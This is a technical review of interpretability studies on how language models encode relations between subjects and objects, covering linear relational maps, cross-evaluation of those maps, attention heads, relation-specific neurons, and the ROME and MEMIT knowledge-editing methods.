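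The number of answers can add to either explanation, since it affects how precise a map has to be. The results of Ravfogel and colleagues conflict only with the stronger claim that many answers make linear decoding impossible.

The main disagreement is whether a model stores hard-to-decode facts in the subject's vector or in weights it uses later. A model could do both. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that early layers might look up attributes in the weights and add them to the subject's vector, and that later layers might then select among them.

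A correlation over 28 relations isn't enough to tell which of these accounts is right. Even if the relations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.7355 would run from about 0.5 to 0.87, and the relations overlap. The father and mother relations share 748 subjects, and many countries' capitals are also their largest cities. Testing seven models doesn't solve this, because all seven were tested on nearly the same relations. A correlation across relations also can't show what happens within one, and Rohweder and colleagues' fact-by-fact results are much weaker. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by training small models on invented facts and repeating some facts a thousand times more often than others while keeping the set of possible answers the same.

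## Does a relation's linear map encode that relation or a broader property?

Researchers usually fit a linear map to one relation and test it on new subjects of the same relation. A high score shows that the map works for those subjects, but not whether it encodes the relation or a broader property. A map from landmarks to their countries might work only for landmarks, or it might give the country associated with almost anything, including foods and languages. Christ and colleagues conclude that linear decoding is "primarily property-based, rather than relation-specific". Their main evidence comes from applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation.

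### Applying every map to every relation

They call this procedure cross-evaluation. If fⱼ is the map for relation j, the table of results has one cell for each pair of relations:

F(j, l) = share of relation l's subjects for which fⱼ gives the right object

Here is an example with invented percentages:

| Map fitted on | Tested on landmark to country | Tested on food to country | Tested on person to instrument |
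|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark to country | 80 | 55 | 0 |
| Food to country | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| Person to instrument | 0 | 0 | 75 |

The diagonal contains the usual scores. The 55 means that the landmark map gives the right country for 55% of foods, even though the fit included no foods. It might turn "sushi" into "Japan". All four scores for the two country relations are high, whereas the 55 and the 60 would be close to zero if each map captured only its own relation. The instrument map shows no such overlap with the country maps.

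Christ and colleagues call these scores faithfulness, but they compare the map's top token with the first token of the true object, whereas Hernandez and colleagues compare it with the model's own answer. Christ and colleagues also mostly train their maps to predict true objects instead of calculating them from Jacobians, though their paper leaves unclear which kind they used for cross-evaluation.

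### Gender, countries and spelling

They began with the 47 relations of the original dataset, using GPT-J. Most maps did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one. The most obvious overlap was among the separate relations for the gender that people associate with an occupation, a personal characteristic and a university degree. The map for each of these also worked on the others.

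Some overlaps don't come from shared meaning. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives. Christ and colleagues suspect this is because many superlatives start with the same token as the basic adjective. If "sweetest" starts with the token "sweet", a map that returns the beginning of the word passes first-token scoring without forming a superlative. Scoring the complete word would probably remove this overlap.

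Few of the 2,162 off-diagonal cells in the table of 47 relations had high scores. In an appendix, Christ and colleagues describe these relations as semantically distinct. The original dataset therefore provides little evidence for their conclusion, but it doesn't refute it, because a map can't be shown to encode a broader property unless the dataset contains another relation with that property.

They therefore built an extended dataset of 79 relations, keeping nearly all the original ones and adding more than 30 that they expected to overlap. The new relations include the countries of ethnic groups and urban areas, the antonyms of nouns and adverbs, and the years of coronations and coups. The expected blocks appeared for countries, antonyms and years, and relations with no property in common scored zero with each other. The Rényi Institute's *Our work on how LLMs store relations selected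 as NeurIPS Spotlight paper*, a summary for non-specialists, gives the example of languages and landmarks, whose maps both find "the country of X". The block structure also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, so it isn't peculiar to GPT-J.

Another block consisted of relations whose answer is already in the question, such as the mathematician after whom a theorem is named. The map only has to copy part of the subject, so it also works for naming the company that makes a semiconductor chip. Christ and colleagues call this the identity property, but it is closer to spelling overlap than to shared meaning.

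Two of their predictions failed. They expected all the gender relations to form one block, but the relations formed two, one for occupations, characteristics and degrees, and the other for the names of authors, scientists, athletes and actors. The objects were "man" and "woman" in both blocks, so having the same possible answers isn't enough for a map to transfer. How the model represents each kind of subject may also matter. For example, a stereotype about nurses and the gender of a named actor could occupy different directions in the residual stream. The researchers also expected the relations involving age to overlap, such as the name for an animal's young and the typical age of people in an occupation. They found no overlap, so the maps didn't reflect the age property that the researchers saw in these relations.

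### Could guessing explain the overlap?

In the extended dataset, the maps for occupations, characteristics and degrees scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects. The occupation map even did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did. But 0.65 isn't impressive when there are only two possible answers. The dataset has 30 characteristics, so 0.65 is about 20 correct answers, compared with 15 for random guessing. If one gender is more common than the other, always guessing that gender would get more than 15 right. The cross-evaluation tables don't include this baseline, although Christ and colleagues use it in later experiments.

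A map's constant can produce such guesses by itself. If the constant strongly favours "man", the map will answer "man" for occupations and degrees alike, and it will score well wherever "man" is the usual answer. The matrix could be all zeros. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* proposes a check for a similar problem, in which a model gives nearly the same answer probabilities for every input:

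collapse score = 1 − H(average p) + average of H(p)

Here p is the model's probability distribution over the possible answers for one input, and H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty scaled from 0 to 1. If the model is certain of "man" for half the inputs and certain of "woman" for the rest, the average distribution is 50–50 and has an entropy of 1. Each separate distribution has an entropy of 0, so the collapse score is 0. If the model gives "man" a probability of 0.9 every time, the average distribution has the same entropy as each separate one, so the score is 1 and a constant fits the model perfectly. Reporting this score for each column of a cross-evaluation table would help readers see which overlaps could come from a constant.

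Some evidence suggests that the constant matters more for some relations than others. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* compared complete LREs with their matrices alone, using relations adapted from BATS. On 14 relations between word forms, GPT-J's maps matched its answers 95% of the time with the constant and 90% without it. On the remaining relations, removing the constant reduced the match from 61% to 40%. The drop was especially large for the colours of things when the paper tested Llama-7b in languages other than English. The complete map scored 70%, the matrix alone scored 19%, and adding just the constant to the subject's vector scored 45%.

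Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the country block because there are many possible answers. A constant that favours Italy won't map sushi to Japan. Guessing could still contribute if a few countries account for many of the answers.

### Fitting 47 maps into one small network

If many maps depend on the same few properties, storing each one separately wastes space. In GPT-J, each map's matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, a set of smaller arrays that produce a matrix when multiplied together.

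Their simple version starts with a vector for the relation, which comes from the language model itself. It compresses this vector to a few numbers, c₁ to c₈ in the example below, and uses them to mix eight small matrices. The matrix for relation r is then

Wᵣ = O(c₁T₁ + … + c₈T₈)S

S compresses the subject's 4,096 numbers to 100, each T is a 100-by-100 matrix, and O expands the result to 4,096 numbers again. All the relations share S, O and the eight T's. They differ only in the c's, which work like a recipe. (The network also produces the constant, by attaching an extra 1 to the subject's vector.)

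If d is the length of the model's vectors and the compressed lengths for the subject, relation and object are dₛ, dᵣ and dₒ, the number of parameters is

N = d(dₛ + dᵣ + dₒ) + dₛdᵣdₒ

With d = 4,096, dₛ = dₒ = 100 and dᵣ = 8, one of the combinations that they tried, this gives

N = 4,096 × 208 + 100 × 8 × 100 = 931,968

That is about 850 times fewer parameters than the separate matrices have. Networks with under a million parameters scored well above their baselines, including a set of Jacobian-based LREs that averaged 0.41. Results got worse when a nonlinear network processed the relation vectors first.

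The comparison is not entirely fair to the LREs. The network was trained and scored on true objects, whereas an LRE approximates the model's output, right or wrong. Each LRE also used only eight examples. The formula Christ and colleagues give for this baseline omits the correction factor β, without which LREs match GPT-J much less often.

The other baseline was a separate low-rank matrix for each relation. These matrices were trained in the same way as the shared network, so this comparison is fairer, but the parameter budget favours the network. A matrix of rank k needs 2 × 4,096 × k parameters. With a million parameters split across 47 relations, each matrix can have a rank of only 2, so it can use only two directions in the subject's vector. In the shared network, each relation can use up to 100.

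The compression scores also appear to have been measured on the training facts. The original dataset has about 11,000 subject–object pairs, so a network with 932,000 parameters has about 84 parameters per fact. Some of the network's success could therefore come from memorising those facts.

Even if the compression is real, it isn't strong evidence that the maps represent broad properties, because the 47 relations in this experiment are the ones with little overlap in meaning. Christ and colleagues recognise this and conclude that the network also exploits some other regularity. For example, a company's headquarters and its chief executive have no property in common, but both maps could start by extracting the same information about which company it is.

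### New subjects and new relations

To test the shared network on new subjects, they trained it on 75% of each relation's facts and tested it on the rest. On the extended dataset, it gave the right object 42% of the time on average, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common object, so it does learn something that applies to new subjects. But it did worse than that guess on 22 of the 79 relations, tied on 8 and beat it on 49. On the original dataset, it matched or beat the guess on 34 of 47 relations.

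As a harder test, Christ and colleagues removed all facts for 20 of the 79 relations from training, then had the network produce a map for each one from its relation vector. Its maps beat guessing the most common answer on 15 of the 20 relations and beat the Jacobian-based maps on 12. But the network succeeded only when a training relation was so similar that the two relations' maps were practically interchangeable. For a held-out relation about countries, it could reuse the map for another country relation.

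The random split makes this easy, because most members of each group stay in the training set. Removing all the country relations at once would show whether the network can construct a map for a property absent from its training data. The results so far suggest it can't. Christ and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because possible relations vary hugely and the dataset contains few of them.

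The results for arithmetic were very different. This test used 50 relations, such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", with numbers up to 200, and held out a random quarter of the relations. The network's maps for the held-out relations were right 96% of the time on average over three runs. Adding 7 falls between adding 6 and adding 8, so a network that has learned this pattern can produce a map for adding 7 without having been trained on it. Relations such as "has capital", "has CEO" and "has currency" don't follow a comparable pattern.

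With random relation vectors, the network could still memorise its training facts, but it did much worse on new ones. With random number vectors instead, small networks couldn't memorise even the training facts. This makes pure memorisation less likely, since the network needs the regularities in the language model's own vectors. But it doesn't show that the language model adds numbers with these maps. The network was trained on correct sums, so it may have learned to add by itself, using the orderly way the model represents numbers. Testing whether the model uses the maps would require an intervention on the model.

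### Exchanging the matrix but keeping the constant

Cross-evaluation moves a complete map from one relation to another. Rohweder and colleagues exchanged only the matrix. They call the constant the anchor, and for a country's capital they combined the anchor of the capital map with the matrix of the largest-city map:

b(capital) + βW(largest city)s

For Australia, this hybrid should give "Sydney" if the matrix determines which question the map answers, and "Canberra" if the constant does.

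The test only works if the two relations have the same subjects but different answers. The two relations share 18 countries in the original dataset, but only 9 of them qualify. Rohweder and colleagues therefore used their enlarged set of 22 countries, for which OLMo-3-7B answered both questions correctly. They also ran the test on 24 athletes, with sport and playing position as the two relations. The table shows how many times the first token of the true object ranked first.

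| Constant from | Subjects | Its own matrix | Matrix from the paired relation | Matrix from currencies | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Country to largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Person to position | 24 | 19 | 21 | not tested | 7 |
| Person to sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | not tested | 6 |

The capital constant still gave 12 capitals when combined with the largest-city matrix. So the constant seems to determine the relation, even though it gave no capitals by itself. With constants recalculated from 500 random sets of other subjects, swapping the matrix reduced each relation's average number of correct answers by at most two.

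A constant could distinguish capitals from largest cities even though it is the same for every country, because, like an added vector, it gives each token its own fixed bonus. Suppose the matrix gives Sydney 7 points, Canberra 6 and Ottawa 1 when the subject is Australia. If the capital constant adds 4 points to every capital, Canberra wins with 10. If the largest-city constant adds 4 to every country's largest city, Sydney wins with 11. The matrix is still needed to favour the right country's capital, since the capital constant alone would give every capital the same 4 points.

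The matrices aren't completely interchangeable, though. A matrix from the currency relation preserved only about half of the successes, and the largest-city constant produced a third fewer correct answers with the capital matrix. The capital and largest-city matrices probably both contain information about a country's cities, which the currency matrix is less likely to contain.

This result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the theory of Ravfogel and colleagues, in which each relation's answer has its own part of the subject's vector and the question erases all the other parts. Under that version, the largest-city matrix should have discarded the capital. But the theory allows the parts to overlap, and they probably do for two relations this similar.

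The evidence also covers only four relations, and Rohweder and colleagues chose β after looking at earlier results that included all the athletes and some of the countries. For sports and positions, the constant may only need to specify the kind of answer, since a quarterback's position already implies the sport. The mother and father relations would be a better pair because both answers are people's names, but their maps hardly ever give the right name, so the exchange can't be tested on them.

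### Do the two findings agree?

Christ and colleagues found that a complete map can work for several relations, while Rohweder and colleagues found that the constant ties a map to one relation. These findings are compatible if a map transfers to another relation only if its constant favours the right answers and its matrix extracts the right information from that relation's subjects. The maps from landmarks and foods to their countries can share both a constant and a matrix, because the answers are all countries and the model may represent the associated country similarly for both kinds of subject. Maps for the gender of occupations and of named actors would have similar constants but different matrices. The maps for capitals and largest cities differ in their constants, although their matrices are similar.

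The experiments with constants conflict with the strongest version of the property account, in which maps don't encode distinct relations. The complete capital map gave the capital for 12 of the 22 countries. None of these capitals is the largest city, so the same map could be right about at most 10 largest cities. The map therefore distinguishes two relations that both fit the description "city in this country". If being a capital also counts as a property, then "property" means little more than "relation", and the two accounts differ only in wording.

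The choice of relations also favours the property account. "Landmark in country" and "food from country" count as different relations because researchers gave them different names, but a model might process both as "Which country?" A stricter test would use pairs of relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer, such as the years in which wars started and ended. Researchers could then cross-evaluate the matrices and constants separately. They would have to score complete answers, because OLMo-3-7B's tokenizer splits 1743 into "174" and "3". First-token scoring would count a map as correct even if it confused the start of the First World War (1914) with its end (1918).

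## Do different relations use the same layers, attention heads and neurons?

A linear map summarises how a model gets from a subject to an object, but it doesn't identify the components involved. Two relations could go through the same stages in roughly the same layers and still use different attention heads and neurons. For example, capitals and instruments might both need a late head to bring the answer to the end of the prompt, but not the same head. So far there is much more evidence for shared stages and layers than for shared heads and neurons.

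### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known description of the route. As in the Miles Davis example, early layers add facts about the subject to its vector (subject enrichment), and later attention heads bring the requested fact to the last position (attribute extraction). Geva and colleagues also report that feedforward layers do most of the enrichment, and that information about the relation reaches the last position before the extraction (relation propagation).

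The evidence comes from GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For each model, Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 CounterFact questions that the model answered correctly. CounterFact is a dataset built for testing knowledge edits.

To find out when information reaches the last position, researchers blocked its attention to other positions in several layers at a time. In "Beats Music is owned by", they could block attention to either the subject, "Beats Music", or the words that state the relation. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, but this effect occurred in earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to arrive before information about the subject.

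One test of enrichment applied the logit lens to the subject's vector. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". On average, the share of the top 50 tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Removing the outputs of ten early feedforward layers in GPT2-XL lowered this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

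To study extraction, they decoded what each attention layer added at the last position. In GPT2-XL, the model's final answer was the top token of at least one of these additions for 68.2% of questions. This fell to 30.2% when the last position couldn't attend to the subject. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more than copy the most prominent fact.

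These results support a common route for CounterFact questions as a group, but they are averages over many relations. Extraction could happen almost always for some relations and rarely for others, and the average could still be 68.2%. In 30.2% of the extraction cases in GPT2-XL, the weights of some head linked the subject's tokens directly to the answer. These links involved 150 different heads, so no single head handles all facts, but this doesn't show how the heads divide up the relations.

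### When the relation and the entity take control

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the order of events more directly, by patching the vector at the last position from one prompt into another. Here "entity" means the item the question is about, such as a country or a verb.

Suppose the original prompt is "The capital of France is". To test the entity, Agarwal inserted the vector from the same question about Japan and checked whether the answer became "Tokyo". To test the relation, Agarwal inserted the vector from a question about the official language of France, which should change the answer to "French". But that vector might contain the word "French" itself, so Agarwal also ran a control with the vector from a question about the official language of Japan. The model should still answer "French" if the vector carries only the relation, but "Japanese" if the answer is copied.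 At the layer where this worked best in each model, the relation alone transferred in 79 to 86% of cases, and the copied answer appeared in at most 11%.

Agarwal defined the onset of control as the first layer where patching succeeded more than 40% of the time and continued to do so at the next layer tested.

| Model | Number of layers | Relation onset | Entity onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
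| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation came first in all four models, and did so at every threshold from 20 to 50%.

Information about an entity such as France is present at the entity's own token in early layers, but it reaches the last position, where the model produces the answer, only in later layers. When Agarwal patched the vector at the entity's token in early layers, the new entity determined the answer 90 to 100% of the time, compared with about 2% for patches at the last position. In late layers the pattern reversed.

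Only three of Agarwal's eight kinds of prompt are factual: capitals, official languages and chemical symbols. The relation test needs two questions about the same entity, and among the factual prompts only capitals and languages appear to form such a pair. So the evidence that factual relations start to control the output early comes, once again, from countries. All eight templates also mention the relation before the entity, which could help explain why the relation's information arrives first. Word order probably isn't the whole explanation, because Geva and colleagues also saw the relation's information arrive first in prompts that arranged the subject and relation differently.

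The components that recall facts may depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feedforward layers are central to recall in GPT-based models, while attention matters more in Qwen-based models. Agarwal found the usual order of stages in Qwen2.5-3B, so models might go through similar stages using different components.

### Partial answers that add up

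Extraction sounds as if one head finds the answer and delivers it. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found that several components each contribute part of the answer, an arrangement they call additive. They used 106 prompts covering 10 relations, mainly with Pythia-2.8b. They divided each head's contribution to a token's logit according to the positions from which the head had taken its information. This gave them four groups of components:

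- Subject heads draw mostly on the subject. For the Colosseum, they promote "Italy" but also "Rome".
- Relation heads draw mostly on the words that state the relation. They promote countries in general.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- Feedforward layers at the last position promote many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one.

"Mostly" means more than ten times as much, a boundary that they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

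In an invented example of this sum, subject heads add 4 points to "Rome" and 3 to "Italy", while relation heads add 3 points each to "Italy", "Spain" and "Egypt". The subject heads alone would produce "Rome", and the relation heads alone would leave the three countries tied. Together they give "Italy" 6 points, "Rome" 4 and the other countries 3. An answer can therefore get the highest total even if no single component scores it above all the others, which may explain some of the cases in which Geva and colleagues saw no extraction.

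A single mixed head can do both jobs. These are the actual contributions of one head in layer 22 for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of":

| Token | From the name | From the relation's words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.40 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| games | 0.27 | 1.08 | 1.35 |
| sports | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.34 |

(The 0.27 is the published total minus the relation's share.) The relation's words contribute slightly more to "games" than to "basketball", and the name's contribution puts "basketball" ahead. The relation's share also depends on the player. For Tom Brady, the same head takes "football" most strongly from the same words. Those words come after the name, so their vectors can already contain information about him.

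Across the dataset, feedforward layers supplied 30% of the correct answer's logit, mixed heads 27%, relation heads 24% and subject heads 18%. These figures exclude some components that lowered the logit, and they varied greatly between relations. The next table shows the percentage increase in the model's loss after Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct contribution to the output. Loss is higher when the right answer is less probable.

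| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | Feedforward layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark to country | 250 | 710 | 375 | 207 |
| Person to university | 128 | 503 | 79 | 714 |
| Person to sport | 17 | 254 | 346 | 483 |
| Country to capital | 67 | 206 | 91 | 223 |
| Person to league | 170 | 97 | 186 | 105 |
| Food to main nutrient | 191 | 11 | 69 | 189 |

Relation heads mattered a great deal for landmarks and very little for nutrients. The starting losses differ, but the contrast is just as clear in absolute terms, since the loss rose by about 3.6 for landmarks and 0.2 for nutrients. No relation had more than 15 subjects, so the exact figures could change with a larger sample. Even so, the results make it unlikely that all relations rely on the same parts of the model to the same degree.

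Different relations can also share attention heads. One relation head in layer 13 was important for both sports and countries. A subject head in layer 22 promoted "basketball" but no other sport. Subject heads like this one act largely the same way whatever the question, so "basketball" still gets a boost when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. These heads seem to specialise in a kind of content, which may be needed for several relations.

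The roles of attention heads also change with model size. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head promoted basketball for Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the words expressing the relation. When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the name, the head no longer favoured the right sport.

The choice of relations limits how far this account extends. Chughtai and colleagues deliberately used facts with clear-cut answers, such as sports, countries and cities. They didn't test facts about chief executives or parents, for which linear maps fail.

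### Reading the relation from individual heads

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) tested whether a linear probe could identify the relation in a sentence from the outputs of individual attention heads. The paper used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The sentences came from FewRel, a dataset whose validation set has 700 examples for each of 16 relations.

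They replaced the two names in each sentence with blanks and had the model fill them in. Just before the model produced the object, they recorded what each head h added to the residual stream:

cₕ = Oₕ(aₕ₁vₕ₁ + aₕ₂vₕ₂ + …)

Here vₕ₁ is the information the head takes from position 1, aₕ₁ is the weight it gives that position, and Oₕ is the matrix that writes the result into the residual stream. For each relation, the researchers kept the 3,000 numbers from these outputs that best separated its examples from the rest. They then trained the probe on five examples of each relation.

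A probe on individual attention heads chose correctly among five relations 90 to 91% of the time in all four models, compared with 75 to 87% for a probe on the whole attention output. This advantage depends on having several examples per relation. With only one, the individual heads scored 38 to 43% and the whole output scored 59 to 66%. With five examples, a probe that used only what the heads took from the subject's last token scored about 65%, so much of the signal comes from other words in the sentence.

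The task became harder with all 16 relations at once. Popovič and Färber report F1, a score that falls when the probe misses examples of a relation or assigns that relation wrongly. Average F1 was 67–72%, depending on the model, but scores varied widely between relations. These are some results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. "Possible objects" is the number of different objects that Wikidata lists for the relation, and "links" is the average number of Wikidata relations that directly connect a subject with its object.

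| Relation | Possible objects | Links | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 1.00 | 99 |
| Voice type | 96 | 1.01 | 91 |
| Crosses (a bridge and a river) | 15,572 | 1.09 | 90 |
| Sport | 2,170 | 1.00 | 76 |
| Follows (in a series) | 1,706,612 | 1.94 | 70 |
| Member of | 79,764 | 1.10 | 64 |
| Mother | 371,609 | 2.00 | 47 |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 2.03 | 41 |
| Part of | 576,931 | 1.66 | 40 |

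The probe was more precise for relations with fewer possible objects. The rank correlation between precision and the number of objects is −0.89, calculated from the published scores for all 16 relations. Precision was also lower when the subject and object had more links. Popovič and Färber suggest that a model may represent several relations between the same two entities at once, in overlapping directions that a linear probe can't easily separate.

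We can't separate these two explanations with this data, because the same six relations have the most objects and the most links. Many of the extra links are probably the same relation in reverse, since a mother's Wikidata entry also lists her child. The low scores on family relations may have a simpler cause, which is that the probe confuses these relations with each other. One sentence describes a woman as the wife of Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger Shroff, and the correct label is "child", because Tiger is Jackie's child. A probe that always recognised a family relation but guessed between mother, child and spouse would be right about a third of the time, not far below the actual scores of 41 to 48%. A table showing which relations the probe confused would settle this.

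Popovič and Färber also measured how much each head contributed to the probe's decision. They multiplied each of the head's numbers by its weight in the probe's preference for the chosen relation over the others, then added the results. If a head supplies the numbers 2 and −1, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, its score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Relations were easier to identify when their signal was concentrated in a few heads than when it was spread over many.

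Popovič and Färber point out that the scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation. The scores therefore don't establish that the model itself uses a few heads for constellations and many for "part of". To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers would have to switch off the heads that matter most to the probe for a given relation and check whether the model gets worse at that relation in particular.

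Part of the probe's signal could come from telltale words, such as "bridge" in a sentence about crossing a river. Popovič and Färber found that only 5 to 8% of the probe's errors aligned strongly with the typical vocabulary of the wrongly predicted relation. This is weak evidence against reliance on telltale words, because they would mostly help the probe get the answer right, and the figure covers only its errors.

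### Switching off relation-specific neurons

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) intervened on the model in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. They looked for neurons in the feedforward layers that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, using 12 relations with more than 300 facts each from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues.

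For each relation, they collected prompts that the model answered correctly, along with four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of a prompt and scored the neuron by how well this average distinguished the relation's prompts from the others. A neuron scores well if its average output is consistently higher for "The CEO of NVIDIA is?" and similar prompts than for prompts about mothers or constellations. They took the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons as the relation's neurons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, that is 0.36% of the neurons in the feedforward layers.

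Most of these neurons were in the middle layers, but different relations mostly had different neurons. People's occupations and athletes' positions shared 297 of their 3,000 neurons, far more than the 11 or so expected by chance. The mother and father relations shared 2,053, but this overlap is hard to interpret because they also share many subjects.

Liu and colleagues then switched off a relation's neurons by setting them to zero, and tested the model on 50 facts they hadn't used to find those neurons. Accuracy dropped clearly for most relations, whereas switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The number of neurons needed to lower accuracy varied widely between relations. For constellations in the smaller model, switching off only 50 reduced accuracy from 80% to 50%. For occupations, accuracy was still about 20% after 50,000 were switched off.

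The neurons also seem able to substitute for one another. In the smaller model, 103 answers survived the removal of the top 1,000 neurons but not of the top 3,000. When Liu and colleagues removed only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000, just 25 of these answers failed.

This is stronger evidence that the model uses these neurons than a probe can provide, but it doesn't establish that they represent the relation. The held-out questions had new subjects but the same templates, so a neuron that detects the word "CEO" would pass both stages. That explanation is less likely because removing the neurons found with English prompts also reduced accuracy in nearly all of the five other languages tested. Some neurons may respond to the type of subject. The chief executive and headquarters relations shared many neurons, and both have companies as subjects. But when Liu and colleagues searched separately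 for neurons that respond to types of subject, most of those they found were not among the relation neurons.

Switching off one relation's neurons often affected others. Removing the neurons for athletes' sports also damaged answers about their positions, perhaps because the model needs the sport to work out the position. Removing the position neurons didn't damage answers about sports. Removing the constellation neurons made answers about landmarks' continents worse, although the two relations have little in common beyond location. Some relations improved, such as mothers in the smaller model, where answers got better after the removal of neurons for 5 of the 11 other relations. The number of shared neurons predicted these effects poorly, so counting them can't replace switching neurons off and measuring what changes.

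The effects on other relations also followed no consistent pattern across the two models, even though both were trained on the same data. For example, removing the neurons associated with a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in the smaller model but worsened them in the larger one. Two relations that depend on the same neurons in one model may therefore not share neurons in a similar model.

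## Do edits to stored facts work equally well for every relation?

Switching off neurons shows whether a model needs them for a relation. A knowledge edit goes further and usually rewrites some of the model's weights. The best-known methods are based on the assumption that a few feedforward layers store facts of every kind, so they change a landmark's city the same way they change an athlete's sport. Researchers have published little about how success varies between relations. They know much more about what happens when they edit several relations of one subject.

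### Tracing facts to the middle layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for locating facts and another for editing them. The locating method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. They first run GPT-2 XL normally on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its internal vectors. In the second run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore one saved vector and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

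Across 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right object from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. At the same token, restoring feedforward outputs ten layers at a time recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng, Bau and colleagues concluded that the middle feedforward layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

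These averages pool facts from many relations, and individual facts don't always follow the average pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. For Madame de Montesson's place of death, it was mainly the title "Madame". When the researchers chose the best location separately for each fact, restoring ten feedforward outputs raised the average probability to 23.6%, compared with 15.0% at the best fixed location. Part of this gap is due to chance, because picking the highest of many noisy measurements inflates the result.

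### How ROME writes a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the editing method from the same paper, treats part of a feedforward layer as a store of keys and values. The layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the nonlinear function produce a vector k, the key. The second matrix, W, turns the key into the layer's output, the value:

Wk = v

To change a model's stored location for the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key for the Space Needle, a value that leads the model to output "Paris", and a new weight matrix that maps the key to the value.

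For the key k\*, it runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject, and averages k at the subject's last token. For the value v\*, it searches for the vector that makes "Paris" as probable as possible when substituted for the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

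The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

C is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia text, so it describes which keys the layer normally receives. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator of Λ cancels. For any other key k′, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk′. If that number is close to 0, the edit barely affects the subject that k′ represents. The update has rank one because every change it makes to the output is a multiple of the same vector, Λ.

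On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the true one. ROME succeeded on 99.9% of edits in GPT-J and on 99.1% of rewordings. After editing, the true object was still more probable for 78.9% of questions about similar subjects, down from 83.0% before.

### Thousands of edits at once

ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT, the method that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from it, makes thousands together. Its change to a layer's matrix is

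Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of K is the key for one new fact, and the matching column of R is the change in output it requires. C₀, which represents the old facts, is the average of kkᵀ multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000. A larger weight preserves old facts better but fits new ones less well. ROME produces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts, so it may miss some targets.

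MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, reruns the model, changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until it changes layer 8 to supply the rest.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT's success rate was 98.9% on the edited prompts and 88.6% on rewordings, and the model preferred the true object for 73.7% of similar subjects. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level because each measure compares the probabilities of two objects.

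### One subject, one key

In a transformer of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at "Smith" in "John Smith's father is" don't depend on "father". They are identical to the vectors at "Smith" in "John Smith's employer is", including the key in every feedforward layer. Whenever the subject comes first, all its relations share the same key in each layer.

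A matrix gives only one output for each input, so the shared key must produce a single value that serves every relation. These layers therefore can't store each triple in a separate slot that the relation helps to choose. The unedited model can still recall the right fact because later layers use the rest of the prompt to select it.

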